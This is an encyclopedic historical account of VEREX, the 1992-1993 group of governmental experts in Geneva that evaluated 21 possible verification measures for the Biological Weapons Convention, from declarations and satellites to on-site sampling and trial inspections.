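# VEREX: the 1991 to 1993 expert assessment of verification measures for the Biological Weapons Convention

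## A treaty without verification and the 1991 mandate

VEREX (short for "verification experts"), officially the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, met in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 to study whether anyone could check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty banning biological and toxin weapons. Any country bound by the convention (a state party) could take part, and Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary chaired. Over four sessions, the experts assessed 21 possible measures, from reading scientific journals to taking samples inside facilities. In their *Report* (1993), they judged that no measure was enough by itself but that some would strengthen the treaty. The report later became the starting point for negotiations on a binding protocol.

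In 1991 the states parties disagreed about whether verification was possible at all, so they gave the group narrow terms of reference that did not require them to settle the question first.

### A ban that turns on purpose

Governments signed the BWC in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to a fact sheet in the Federation of American Scientists archive, *Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference 1991* (1991). Under Article I, states parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins (poisons that living things make) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

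Purpose therefore decides what is lawful. A laboratory may grow a strain of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the same fermenter, the vessel in which manufacturers grow microbes, can serve either purpose. The treaty has no list of forbidden organisms and no quantity above which possession becomes a breach. This breadth is deliberate. States parties review the convention roughly every five years, and the Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992) reaffirmed that the ban covers every agent and toxin, natural or altered, however made. That wording covers agents produced by new science, but it gives inspectors no clear test for a violation.

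Some delegations at that conference tried to draw a line between forbidden and permitted work. To do this, the Soviet Union proposed working out definitions, together with lists and threshold values for agents, facilities and equipment. Germany, the Netherlands and Canada offered an indicative list that included the bacteria causing anthrax and plague and the toxin ricin. They meant it only to help states fill in their annual reports, and said it would not narrow Article I. Neither proposal went into the Final Declaration.

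Specialists call equipment, agents and knowledge that serve both peaceful and hostile ends "dual use". In the speech *Conference Can Strengthen Biological Weapons Regime* (1991), Ronald Lehman, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the 1991 conference that biological agents, unlike chemical weapons, require no ingredient or machine that serves only weapons production. He added that many of the agents occur naturally on the territory of states parties, that any country with a modest pharmaceutical industry could make them, and that much medical research looks just like the early stages of a weapons programme.

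Concealment is a separate obstacle. In *Verifying the BWC* (2023), James Revill of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) recalls the Dutch delegation to VEREX remarking in 1992 that nobody was naive enough to expect a notice board announcing a centre for biological weapons. An inspector might never find the right building, or might find it but be unable to tell what it was for. A satellite or a tip-off could help locate the building, but determining its purpose takes evidence about intent, such as records, staff interviews, or output that no civilian customer would need.

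### What the treaty offered instead

The negotiators of 1972 did not try to solve this. According to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019), the United States wanted to separate biological weapons from chemical ones, which diplomats in Geneva had long handled together, and the Soviet Union would not consider on-site verification until 1986. The negotiators instead required the treaty's members to consult one another and gave them the right to lodge complaints.

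Article V requires states parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. The 1991 conference set deadlines for these consultations. A state with a concern could ask the three depositaries (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, which handled the treaty's formal business) for a consultative meeting. They then had to convene an informal preparatory meeting within 30 days of the request and the formal meeting within 60.

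Under Article VI, a state that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, and should supply all the evidence it can. By September 1991 no state had done so. The procedure was weak because a complainant needed evidence but had no right to investigate. The Soviet Union, which the United States was accusing of violations, could also veto any action by the Council.

States parties had added a third element in 1986, the confidence-building measures, an annual exchange of information that was politically rather than legally binding. In 1991 they enlarged it. The revised forms covered:

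- high-containment laboratories and national biological defence programmes;
- unusual outbreaks of disease;
- policy on publishing research, and contacts between scientists;
- national legislation;
- past offensive and defensive programmes, back to 1946;
- plants making licensed human vaccines.

Reports went to the United Nations by 15 April each year. Nobody had the authority to check them.

Few states sent reports. Lehman put participation at a quarter of the parties and suggested this was because many countries had no relevant facilities and small foreign ministries lacked staff. The conference therefore added a form on which a government could tick "nothing to declare". It made little difference at first. By 1993, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, 58 of the more than 130 parties had reported at least once, and only 12 had reported in all seven rounds. Most states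 that didn't report had nothing to hide, so a missing report was weak evidence of wrongdoing.

### The positions in September 1991

Delegations from 78 states parties attended the Third Review Conference, which ran from 9 to 27 September 1991. According to its committee chairman, all delegations noted that the convention lacked a verification mechanism, and many considered procedures for verifying compliance fundamentally important. Many also wanted experts to study whether a verification regime was feasible before anyone designed one. Governments' written proposals differed widely on what should come next.

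Nigeria made the most far-reaching proposal. It wanted government experts to start meeting by March 1992 and to work out a verification regime in an additional protocol, ready for the next review conference. The experts would also classify violations as minor or major and set sanctions for each. Chile and Brazil also wanted work to begin on "the elaboration of verification measures", but in a separate body from the one dealing with confidence-building, so that verification, the harder subject, would be studied independently. Hungary expected a verification system to grow out of voluntary practice. It welcomed an initiative under which willing states would open their declared facilities to each other so that their reports could be checked on site.

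Other governments concentrated on better reporting. Yugoslavia asked for annual declarations of all relevant facilities under a more binding system. The Soviet Union, besides its definitions and thresholds, supported making the confidence-building measures politically or legally binding. It also offered a longer list of data on defence laboratories but wanted to drop the exchange of information on unusual outbreaks. China's proposal on Article V dealt only with improving the exchange of information.

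Speaking for the United States, Lehman told the conference that the convention was "not effectively verifiable" and that his government knew of no way to make it so, by amendment or redesign. He argued that no technology, available or in prospect, could reliably distinguish research or production for weapons from peaceful work, so inspections would miss violations and deter nobody. An inspection that found nothing would, he said, create false confidence and make cheating easier, and a failed regime would discredit verification in other arms control treaties. He added that measures that harmed biological defence programmes or peaceful biology were unacceptable in any case.

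The first step is the strongest, and VEREX would spend much of its time on it. The second follows less surely. In the same speech Lehman reported that the United States had found "some firm evidence of noncompliance", so at least some illicit programmes left traces. International inspectors might still miss them, because a government may rely on intelligence that no inspection could supply. But the evidence counts against the claim that a regime would have no value in detecting violations. The warning about false confidence depends on governments reading a clean inspection as proof of innocence, which they need not do. Others were already treating verification as a matter of degree. A paper in the UNIDIR Newsletter (1991), published that June, discussed openness as a way to verify compliance, deter violations and build confidence.

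Part of the dispute was over what "verification" meant. Revill notes that states parties have understood verification of the BWC differently and have never clearly agreed on a definition. A government that thinks verification must catch a state determined to cheat will reject measures that another government would accept for making cheating more likely to be exposed.

The Gulf War earlier in 1991 added to the pressure for at least a study. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) recounts how the war made Iraq's biological weapons programme headline news and drew attention to the convention's lack of verification. Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it attended the preparatory meeting that April as a signatory and the September conference as a full state party. According to Lehman, Iraq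 denied ever having had a biological weapons programme in the same documents in which it reported its ratification. Advocates of verification saw this as an example of how little a state's word was worth without a check. Lehman concluded instead that states parties should put violators under collective pressure, though he conceded that no one really knew how much Iraq had produced.

The Soviet case was more awkward, because the accused was a depositary of the treaty and had a delegation in the room. Lehman charged that the Soviet Union and other states had "extensive active biological weapons programs" in violation of the convention. The conference adopted its Final Declaration by consensus, and the text named no state. It expressed concern at statements "by some States parties" that compliance had been open to grave doubt in certain cases. Supporters of verification could argue that if the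 convention had failed to restrain one of its own depositaries, it needed checks. Sceptics could answer that violations were hard to establish, since a programme that large had gone on for years without anyone settling the matter.

Talks on a chemical weapons treaty offered a model for the BWC. The end of the Cold War and the Gulf War had sped up the talks, and the draft treaty contained a detailed verification mechanism. According to Revill and colleagues, some governments and experts saw this as an opening for the biological treaty too. The review conference urged negotiators to finish the chemical treaty by 1992 and put its relevance to the BWC on the agenda of the next review. How far the model applied to biology was open to dispute because, as Lehman pointed out, biology has no equivalent of a chemical precursor useful only for weapons.

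### The mandate

A Polish diplomat, S. Gizowski, coordinated the consultations on a possible expert group. Lehman had said that the United States, despite its doubts, could support a multilateral study of technical feasibility if it had specific goals and a limited duration, included only government representatives, reported by consensus, and had no mandate to draft verification provisions. Any decision on further work would have to wait for the results.

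The mandate the conference adopted, reproduced at the start of VEREX's report, met almost all of these terms. VEREX would consist of governmental experts, begin on 30 March 1992 and preferably finish before the end of 1993. It would "identify and examine" potential measures, whereas Nigeria had wanted the experts to develop a regime. The advocates did gain a group that was open to all states parties and dealt with verification separately from confidence-building, as Chile and Brazil had asked. The preamble to the mandate also recognized that "effective verification could reinforce the Convention". Both sides could accept that wording, because a government that thought effective verification impossible could still agree that it would be useful.

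VEREX was to look for measures that could determine two things about a state party:

1. whether it was developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining agents or toxins without a peaceful justification for their type and quantity;
2. whether it was doing the same with weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed for hostile use of such agents.

Both questions follow Article I closely, but the evidence for each differs. There are many innocent explanations for a culture of bacteria but very few for a munition built to spread it. The conference also told the experts to consider the broad range of natural or altered agents that could be used in war, so they could not simplify the task by testing each measure against only a few familiar diseases. They could consider measures singly or in combination.

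For judging the measures, the conference listed six main criteria:

1. the strengths and weaknesses of a measure, including how much information it gives, how good that information is, and what it misses;
2. whether it can tell prohibited from permitted activity;
3. whether it can resolve ambiguities about compliance;
4. what technology, materials, staff and equipment it needs;
5. its financial, legal, safety and organizational implications;
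6. its impact on research, scientific cooperation, industry and other permitted work, and on the confidentiality of trade secrets, which the report calls commercial proprietary information.

The second criterion addresses Lehman's objection, and the sixth reflects a concern, shared by Lehman and many developing countries, that controls would interfere with peaceful biology. The mandate did not weight the criteria or set a standard for meeting them, including how reliable a measure had to be to count as effective. If an inspection did well on the first three criteria and badly on the last three, the experts could describe the trade-off without having to resolve it.

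The restriction to "a scientific and technical standpoint" had a similar effect. Delegations could discuss sampling, satellites or factory audits without committing their governments to accept any of them, which probably made American participation possible. The restriction also kept VEREX from making the political judgement of how much intrusion a country should tolerate in return for how much assurance. VEREX could not draft treaty text. When it later studied some combinations of measures, it stated that these were not proposals for a verification regime, since proposing one was "not part of the mandate of the Group". It was to take account of information that states parties provided, but had no authority to investigate Iraq or the Soviet Union. The mandate also left out sanctions, which Nigeria had wanted the experts to consider, and the investigation of alleged use of biological weapons,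 for which the conference looked to the UN Secretary-General.

VEREX also had to adopt its report by consensus. Any delegation could therefore hold out against a sentence it disliked, and the wording would tend towards what the most sceptical government could accept. This made the text blander, but it also meant that no government could later dismiss the findings as the other side's opinion, which mattered because the study's main doubter was the United States.

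Once finished, the report came under a different rule. It would go to all states parties, and if a majority of them asked the depositaries for a conference to examine it, one would be held to "decide on any further action". Lehman's terms had included no such provision. Although a single state could block a phrase in the report, it could not keep the report from reaching a conference. The convention had 134 states parties by November 1993, according to FAS's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1993), so 68 requests would be enough. Without them, the report would have waited for the Fourth Review Conference, due by 1996, whose agenda already included the question of "legally binding improvements to the Convention".

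## How the experts rated the 21 measures one by one

### From a list to an evaluation

VEREX opened in Geneva on 30 March 1992. Tibor Tóth chaired it, and 53 states parties sent experts, including Iraq, Russia and the United States. Attendance fell to 46 states at the second session, in November and December, and to 42 at the third, which ended on 4 June 1993. By then VEREX had adopted a written evaluation of every measure.

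At the first session, delegations only suggested measures, which Tóth compiled into one list on the understanding that listing a measure implied no judgement of its usefulness. At the second session, the experts described each measure, covering its definition, the technology available, its capabilities and its limitations. They left value judgements for the third session, when they assessed the measures against the six criteria in the mandate.

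Tóth assigned each measure to a rapporteur, an expert acting in a personal capacity, who introduced it, led the discussion and wrote the summary. The group then argued over the text until it could adopt the summary by consensus. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists both original and revised versions of several summaries among the working papers. The rapporteurs came from countries with very different views of verification. For example, an Iranian expert handled interviews and visual inspection, and a Canadian handled satellites. The United States, despite its doubts about verification, submitted nine working papers at the second session, more than any other delegation. The ones UNODA lists include papers on transporting samples, the cost of inspections and monitoring by instruments.

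Delegations disagreed about whether to score the measures with numbers. Iran presented a quantitative model, and such a model might have condensed the results to a single page. India, the Netherlands and Sweden sounded out other delegations and found that most preferred words to numbers, at least to begin with. To use numbers, the experts would have had to agree on input values for measures that hardly anyone had studied, and the figures could have given a false sense of objectivity. The experts settled on written lists of capabilities and limitations, with quantitative analysis where it seemed useful.

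The experts also borrowed the concepts of sensitivity and specificity from the theory of testing. Sensitivity is the chance that a measure will detect a violation when there is one, and specificity is the chance that it will raise no alarm when there is no violation. The guidance linked sensitivity to the amount of information a measure provides and specificity to the quality of that information. This blurs both terms, because a measure can produce a lot of data and still miss a violation. For declarations, satellites and aircraft, the experts used words such as "low" in their ratings and gave no percentages.

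Specificity matters a great deal here because nearly all biological facilities are innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors test 1,000 sites, 2 of which are making weapons. If the test catches both and correctly clears 99% of the innocent sites, it still raises about 10 false alarms, so only 2 of the roughly 12 alarms are real. A second test, just as specific, would remove nearly all the false alarms, provided its errors had different causes. If the first test had picked up a bacterium that lives naturally in the local soil, repeating it would probably find the bacterium again.

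### The list

At the second session, the experts made notifications, which are reports of new or unforeseen events such as an accidental release, part of declarations. They also added exchange visits as an off-site measure, so the total stayed at 21. Some delegations objected to a proposal to merge matching off-site and on-site measures, arguing that criteria such as legal implications might apply differently inside a facility. In the table, measures 1 to 12 are off-site and measures 13 to 21 are on-site.

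| No. | Measure | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surveillance of publications | Shows general trends cheaply | Banned work is unlikely to appear in print |
| 2 | Surveillance of legislation | Can help explain dual-use work | A missing law is not evidence of a violation |
| 3 | Data on transfers and production | Can indicate production capacity | Dates quickly and may be confidential |
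| 4 | Multilateral information sharing | May point to undeclared activity | Voluntary, and errors can cause false suspicion |
| 5 | Exchange visits | Openness between scientists | Covers only agreed subjects |
| 6 | Declarations | Baseline for the other measures | No state would declare a violation |
| 7 | Surveillance by satellite | Wide coverage and an archive of images | Cannot see inside buildings |
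| 8 | Surveillance by aircraft | Fine detail, notably at open-air test sites | Flight permission gives warning |
| 9 | Ground-based surveillance | Possible use at open-air test sites | Poor at identifying agents from a distance |
| 10 | Sampling and identification | Little intrusion | Low chance of a relevant sample |
| 11 | Observation | General view of a site and local health | Imprecise |
| 12 | Auditing | Can follow up a specific concern | Records may be too thin for a conclusion |
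| 13 | Exchange visits (international arrangements) | Openness and shared technical knowledge | Unlikely to tell banned from permitted work |
| 14 | Interviewing | Purpose and scale of the work | Depends on honest, informed staff |
| 15 | Visual inspection | Capacity and possible undeclared activity | Misses equipment already removed |
| 16 | Identification of key equipment | Specialists can judge what a plant can do | Most equipment is dual-use |
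| 17 | Auditing | Links people, events and facilities | Forged records may pass |
| 18 | Sampling and identification | Can identify an agent | A negative result does not clear a site |
| 19 | Medical examination | Can reveal exposure to an agent | Vaccination and local disease confuse results |
| 20 | Continuous monitoring by instruments | Technically possible at any facility | No instrument could identify a violation alone |
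| 21 | Continuous monitoring by personnel | Detailed knowledge of a facility | Very costly and intrusive |

### Open information and declarations

Measures 1 to 4 rely on material that already exists or that states volunteer. Max Gevers of the Netherlands, the rapporteur for all four, described them as fairly cheap and barely intrusive. They would need a few specialists and a computer with links to the main databases, though translation could be expensive. Decisive evidence would be hard to get from them. Open research usually appears in print a year or two after the work, and there is far too much of it to read without agreed search terms, which the experts had not yet chosen. Disease reports might offer more, since an unusual outbreak can be a sign of an accidental release. The experts expected such monitoring mainly to help inspectors choose sites and decide what to look for there.

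The experts thought exchange visits would work best as an enhanced confidence-building measure. The off-site and on-site versions of these visits were so similar that the list arguably contained only 20 different measures.

Declarations fared much better. Annabelle Duncan of Australia, who wrote the evaluation, gave them "a high status in terms of potential utility", even though VEREX considered them poor at detecting violations. Their sensitivity was low because no government would report its own violation. Their specificity was reasonably high because a truthful report of lawful work should not raise an alarm. The specificity rating seems generous, since Duncan also warned that incomplete or inaccurate declarations could create new ambiguities, and the patchy returns under the confidence-building measures suggest that honest gaps would be common.

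The main argument for declarations is that they make other measures more useful. A declaration commits a government to an account of its facilities and programmes, which others can compare with what they find. A large fermentation plant in a satellite photograph means little by itself, but if the country has not declared it, the government would have to explain the omission. Inspectors who know a site's function in advance can bring the right specialists and spend less time there. Continuous monitoring depends on declarations even more, because whoever does it must know which processes and agents to monitor. Duncan concluded that all the other measures relied on declared information to some degree.

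Declarations made over several years could also show what work is normal in a country. A new vaccine laboratory would look less suspicious in a state that had been reporting a growing vaccine programme. Declarations would be less useful in this way where governments know little about their own industry. States that enforce good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making medicines, would already have much of the information, while others would have to start collecting it.

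The experts didn't settle what states should declare. At the second session, suggestions included:

- biological defence facilities and past weapons programmes;
- vaccine plants and laboratories handling dangerous pathogens;
- chambers for testing aerosols (fine airborne particles or droplets);
- mass vaccination campaigns;
- all research on the smallpox virus;
- imports and exports of listed agents and equipment.

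One suggestion was to leave out research programmes, which the convention does not specifically mention and where worries about confidentiality might be greatest. This would have reduced the paperwork but also hidden the early stages of a weapons programme. Another was to report "unusual" disease outbreaks, but nobody had defined "unusual". Publishing the names of laboratory staff could also expose them to attacks by animal rights activists or terrorists.

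### Looking from outside

Gordon Vachon of Canada assessed what a verification body could buy from commercial satellite companies. The best optical images had a resolution of 2 to 10 metres, enough to show roads, security fences, large buildings and some waste treatment tanks. An archived picture would arrive within one to three days, but a new one could take up to eight weeks, or longer in extreme cases, because of cloud, orbits and other customers' orders. Radar worked at night and in almost all weather but gave a coarser image. Each picture would cost roughly 2,000 to 5,000 Canadian dollars, so a verification body could afford a few images of a suspect site. The experts saw very little value in scanning the whole world.

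A more basic problem was that microbiological work has no distinctive signs visible from outside. A complete weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building, and its power lines, cooling equipment and waste tanks may look like those of a brewery or a vaccine plant. VEREX therefore rated satellites low both for detecting violations and for distinguishing banned from permitted work. Better cameras and faster delivery of images would not have changed these ratings much. Satellites could still help check a declaration, locate a site that another source had reported, or show recent construction or demolition.

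Cameras on aircraft could pick out objects centimetres or tens of centimetres across, and aircraft could fly below cloud. The images might reveal the layout of an open-air weapons test, such as a grid of sampling instruments. But the host country would have to permit the flight and would see the flight plan, which would give it time to clear the site. Some delegations also worried that the cameras would record things unrelated to biological weapons.

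Laser instruments at a plant's fence could detect proteins in the air within about a kilometre, but could not identify the organism they came from. Biosensors, which use antibodies or other biological molecules to recognize a target, were more exact, but they needed a separate probe for each agent and a sample concentrated in liquid. A violator would in any case filter the exhaust air, so Åke Bovallius of Sweden expected samples taken outside a plant to contain nothing relevant most of the time. If one did contain a suspicious organism, it would be hard to show where it had come from.

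Observation required less equipment. Inspectors would watch traffic and security around a site, and ask residents about disease, vaccination and environmental damage. This might tell them a good deal about the surrounding area but much less about the work inside the site. The experts saw off-site audits mainly as a way to follow up an existing concern, using records held outside the facility such as customs papers and pollution reports.

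### Inspecting the facility

VEREX found that on-site sampling could provide "key information" for resolving some doubts about compliance, because it could identify an agent. For example, sampling might show that a supposed animal feed factory was growing the plague bacterium. Most of the other measures could at best show that a factory was capable of making a weapon.

Patrice Binder of France set out how sampling would work. Samples could come from fermenters, raw materials, finished products, air filters, drains or laboratory animals. Either the inspectors or the plant's staff would take them while the other side watched. Portable kits would give a provisional answer on the spot. Any sample that tested positive would then go to at least two accredited, independent laboratories, with a record of everyone who had handled it on the way. The laboratories could use more sensitive methods, especially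 the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. In 1992 PCR was not yet available as a hand-held test.

Inspectors would still have to interpret a positive result, because the organism might be common in the region or the plant might have a lawful reason to hold it. The experts therefore wanted a profile of what normally lived at the site, and recommended taking several samples and using more than one analytical technique. Extra laboratory tests reduce the risk of misidentifying the organism, but inspectors would need the plant's declaration, records or staff to learn why it was there.

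A negative result proved less than a positive one, because inspectors could sample the wrong room or arrive after staff had sterilized the equipment, and for some agents nobody had developed a suitable test. Sampling was most useful when other information had already narrowed down what inspectors were looking for, and least useful for proving that a site was complying with the convention.

At an informal meeting during the third session, the Swiss delegation presented a study of Q fever to illustrate what sampling and identification could do. People usually catch this bacterial disease from cattle, sheep or goats. It is an apt example because the bacterium is a potential weapon and also infects farm animals naturally.

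Companies had reason to fear sampling because in biotechnology the microbe itself may be the trade secret, and anyone who took away a living sample could grow more of it. The experts discussed testing samples with the plant's own equipment, or killing the organisms before they left the site. Killing them would stop a rival from growing the strain but not from reading its DNA, and some laboratory tests would no longer work. Running a field laboratory or a dedicated reference laboratory could also be very expensive.

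Bovallius, who also covered key equipment, thought specialists could learn a great deal from a plant's machinery. The stages after fermentation, in which manufacturers separate, purify and dry a product, differ so much between products that an expert can often tell when the equipment does not match the declared purpose. Missing equipment was also informative, because certain viruses are very difficult to produce safely without high containment, the barriers that keep dangerous organisms from escaping. But a plant's managers could accept the risk and produce them anyway, and staff could hide portable equipment before a visit.

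Auditors would look for contradictions between records. The experts thought it unlikely that anyone could run a banned programme without leaving paperwork, so vaccination lists, waste records and culture collections might reveal it even if the production logs looked normal. A carefully forged second set of records might escape notice, especially if the auditors checked only some files to protect trade secrets.

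Interviews were less reliable. Managers could coach employees to avoid questions, and employees who talked might face punishment. In a well-hidden programme, most staff might believe their work was peaceful. Visual inspection could reveal locked areas, unusual safety precautions or undeclared equipment, and inspectors could use what they saw to check what staff had told them.

Medical examination could provide evidence independent of what employees say. Antibodies in a worker's blood can show past infection or vaccination, so antibodies to a disease absent from the area would need an explanation. The test would show little where the disease was common or where a government had vaccinated the whole population. Workers might also refuse to give blood for legal, religious or personal reasons, and a false positive could do considerable harm.

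### Monitoring without a break

Continuous monitoring would have kept instruments or inspectors inside a facility for long periods. Roque Monteleone Neto of Brazil, the rapporteur for this measure, described instruments that could record temperature, acidity, waste, and water and electricity use, alongside video cameras. Many factories already used such devices for quality control. But these readings give only indirect evidence, since making a vaccine and making a weapon can require the same temperature and nutrients. The VEREX experts knew of no commercial device that could take a sample and identify the organism in real time. Finland raised the idea of using laboratory animals as monitors, and Brazil suggested compulsory reports of illness among a facility's workers.

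Resident inspectors could interpret what they saw, and the experts thought specialists might help distinguish lawful from banned work. But the measure would place heavy demands on inspectors and facilities. The second-session summary envisaged inspectors on duty 24 hours a day, with access to every production area, storeroom, archive and personnel file, subject to safety rules and an agreement with the facility. Some inspectors might need vaccination against the agents they were looking for. Both forms of monitoring could contaminate a production batch and expose trade secrets, so the experts wanted precise rules on what would trigger monitoring and when it would end.

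The United States contributed a paper on the costs of continuous monitoring at Votkinsk, a Soviet missile factory where American inspectors were stationed under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The comparison was useful for estimating staff and expenses, but the inspectors there had a much simpler task because they were watching for large missiles leaving the factory. A biological inspector might be looking for a vial that could fit in a pocket.

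## Combined measures, trial inspections and the 1993 conclusions

### The search for synergy

Since every measure had serious gaps, VEREX spent part of its third session on what several measures could do together. Sweden and the United Kingdom proposed the method for assessing combinations. Tóth asked Åke Bovallius and Graham Pearson, head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down, to lead the work. Brazil, France and Russia submitted their own papers on combinations, but the experts agreed to use a single method.

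Combining measures usually adds together their strengths and weaknesses. The Swedish and British method looked only for synergy, meaning combined effects that differ from that sum. For example, analysts could get a lead by comparing a satellite photograph with a declaration and finding a factory that had not been declared, when neither source alone would have given them one.

For each combination, the experts went through three steps:

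1. They reviewed the capabilities of each measure and recorded any that became stronger as an "enhanced capability".
2. They reviewed the limitations and recorded any that the other measures removed or reduced, also as an enhanced capability.
3. They reviewed the limitations again and recorded any that grew worse as an "enhanced limitation".

The experts could not assess every combination of measures. The 21 measures form 210 pairs, and judging each pair against the six mandate criteria would have required 1,260 assessments, all adopted by consensus. There are 2,097,130 possible combinations of two or more measures. The experts called a systematic study impractical and chose five examples.

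| Example | Measures combined | Main gain | Enhanced limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Declarations, multilateral information sharing, satellites, visual inspection | Signs of undeclared activity and better-aimed inspections | None identified |
| B | Publications, legislation, data on transfers and production, multilateral information sharing | Better search terms at lower cost | None identified |
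| C | Interviews, visual inspection, key equipment, auditing, sampling | Better separation of banned from permitted work | Greater risk to confidential information |
| D | Declarations, multilateral information sharing, visual inspection | Signs of undeclared activity and better-aimed inspections | States may supply less information |
| E | Declarations and all the measures in B | Cross-checks on what states declare | None identified |

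Most of the gains from combining measures came from cross-checking and focus. For instance, a declaration that matches a country's published research and trade data is some evidence of compliance. Declarations were by far the most useful measure to combine with others. In the rapporteurs' lists, they appear alongside all 20 other measures.

The "none identified" entries are weak evidence that none exist. Example A is example D with satellites added, yet the experts found an enhanced limitation only in D. They did not explain this limitation, but presumably a government that expects inspectors to follow up on its data will volunteer less. Adding satellites would not make that government more forthcoming, so A should have the same limitation. VEREX acknowledged that it might have missed important synergies, good and bad, in all five examples.

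### How an inspection team would combine its tools

Example C shows most clearly how combining measures was supposed to work. In an invented case, a plant has 40 places where inspectors could take samples. In interviews, staff describe one production line as closed. On a walk through the building, the team sees that someone has cleaned it recently. An equipment specialist notices a machine on the line that the plant's declared product does not need, and an auditor finds waste records for a month when the line was supposedly idle. The team can now take a handful of samples from that line instead of sampling all 40 places. A positive result would also be more informative, because the team could interpret it using the records and interviews it already has.

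The experts thought a combined inspection would need few extra staff or safety precautions, since a team would already be on site. The drawback was confidentiality, because by the end of the visit the same inspectors would know the plant's layout, equipment, records and microbes, and could piece together how the company makes its product.

The Swiss study of Q fever, which VEREX attached to its summary of the third session, applied a similar sequence to one disease. The Swiss experts assumed that someone had already reported a suspicious site and that the host would not let any living organism leave it. The inspectors would first look at the equipment and storage rooms. They would then take samples, test them on the spot with antibodies, kill the organisms chemically and send the remains to a laboratory for DNA analysis.

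Identifying the bacterium would be fairly simple, but finding out why the plant had it would be harder. The inspectors would ask whether the country vaccinated people against Q fever, as Australia had done for several thousand slaughterhouse workers in the 1980s. Large stocks of killed bacteria would be consistent with a vaccine programme. If the plant claimed to be making a live, weakened vaccine, the inspectors would have to compare the vaccine strain with its parent, and they could not rule out a deliberate swap. The Swiss experts still concluded that their scheme would identify a violation reliably in most situations. Their assumption that the inspectors already knew which building to visit and which organism to look for made this easier.

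### What the method left out

The method could not measure how much a combination improved detection. In their tables, the experts qualified nearly every gain with "may" and gave none a probability. They also did not estimate how closely the errors of different measures were related. For example, a plant manager who can coach staff for interviews can also prepare the records for an audit, so an interview and an audit that agree may be less independent than they seem.

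The five examples also omitted an obvious combination, declarations followed by a full on-site inspection. Examples A and D include declarations but only a visual inspection, while C has the full inspection without declarations. Some delegations suggested looking at declarations and on-site inspections together later.

The experts also never decided what would trigger an inspection. Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, recalled that on-site inspection had wide support from the start of VEREX, but that the experts did not address whether inspectors would investigate a suspicion or confirm compliance. Among the delegations, India suggested unannounced visits to any site, declared or not. Iran proposed that the World Health Organization monitor declared facilities every year, and Peru wanted both follow-up visits and challenge inspections, which one state can demand when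 it suspects another. These options differ greatly in cost and in their burden on industry, but all of them could use the same interviews, audits and samples.

VEREX left these choices open, but UN inspectors in Iraq had to design a complete monitoring system. According to SIPRI, in 1994 the inspectors did not expect any single element of the system to reveal a secret programme quickly, but they designed the elements to do so together. This supports combining measures. However, Iraq had to accept monitoring under Security Council resolutions after losing a war, and inspectors would have much less power under a treaty among willing members.

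### The trial inspections

Governments had also begun to try inspections in real plants. The Netherlands and Canada jointly inspected a large vaccine factory, and the United Kingdom inspected a pharmaceutical pilot plant, where a company tries out a process before full production. Both were demanding choices, because a vaccine factory may grow dangerous organisms for lawful reasons and a pilot plant may hold secrets about products not yet on the market.

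At an informal meeting during the third session, all three governments reported that the access they had given had not compromised commercial confidentiality. VEREX recorded this as a national finding and added that delegations would need to do more work on protecting trade secrets before they could reach consensus.

*Программа тренировочных инспекций по проверке соблюдения КБТО Соединенного Королевства* (1994), the United Kingdom's summary report on its practice inspections, gives a fuller account of how such visits worked. It covers four visits to biotechnology, pharmaceutical and vaccine plants. The British wanted to know whether inspectors could see enough to judge compliance without unacceptably harming the company. They relied on "managed access", in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the team may see. If the host refuses entry to a room, the two sides look for another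 way to answer the inspectors' question.

In most cases the plants could allow a great deal of access. Where they kept inspectors out of an area, documents became crucial. The inspectors became much more confident when the explanations they received were consistent with each other and made technical and commercial sense. Audits, interviews and checks of key equipment reinforced one another, while any one of them alone had little or no value. These findings from real plants fit VEREX's reasoning about example C.

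The United Kingdom was more cautious about confidentiality than the 1993 finding might suggest. Preparation could greatly reduce the risk but not remove it, and individually harmless pieces of information could be sensitive when combined. The main burden on the companies was the time senior managers had to spend with the inspectors. Declarations could reduce this burden by shortening visits, and Annabelle Duncan had predicted in her evaluation for VEREX that declarations would also make inspections less confrontational.

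It is hard to generalize from so few visits. The governments and companies cooperated, and nobody had hidden a weapons programme. The trials could therefore show whether inspections were practical and what they cost a company, but they provided almost no evidence about the chance of catching a violator. To test that, a host would have had to stage a mock violation and try to conceal it from the team. In their summary, the British claimed that inspectors with sufficient access could establish with confidence that a site had no hidden illegal activity. That is a strong claim to base on four visits, and it depends heavily on what counts as "sufficient" access. The British said this would vary from site to site, and they found that many access problems, and their solutions, were specific to one plant.

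Negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty had far more practical experience to draw on. Robert Mathews, writing in the Harvard Sussex Program's quarterly journal in March 2000, recalled that governments had held many national trial inspections in the chemical industry. Trials in biology continued for years after VEREX. Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden's *Report of a trial random visit to a biopharmaceutical production facility* (1998) describes one, and Iran's *Report of a national trial visit* (1999) describes another, at a vaccine and serum plant. Yet according to CSIS's *U.S. Industry Experts' Plans for Treaty Monitoring* (2004), the prevailing view was still that nobody could monitor the convention effectively without exposing trade or defence secrets. The industry experts behind that study disagreed and were planning further trials.

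### Which agents, and how much?

To apply Article I, a verification body would need some idea of which agents to look for and how much of each was normal. Volker Beck, a German military adviser, led consultations on the question, and VEREX attached the resulting paper to its summary of the third session.

Beck argued that some measures would not work without a list of agents. A government cannot declare its work on agents of concern, or report an unusual outbreak, until it knows which organisms and diseases count. Analysts would also need a list to choose search terms for the scientific literature. Sampling does not require a list, but one would help inspectors choose which tests to bring, since they can carry only a limited number to a site.

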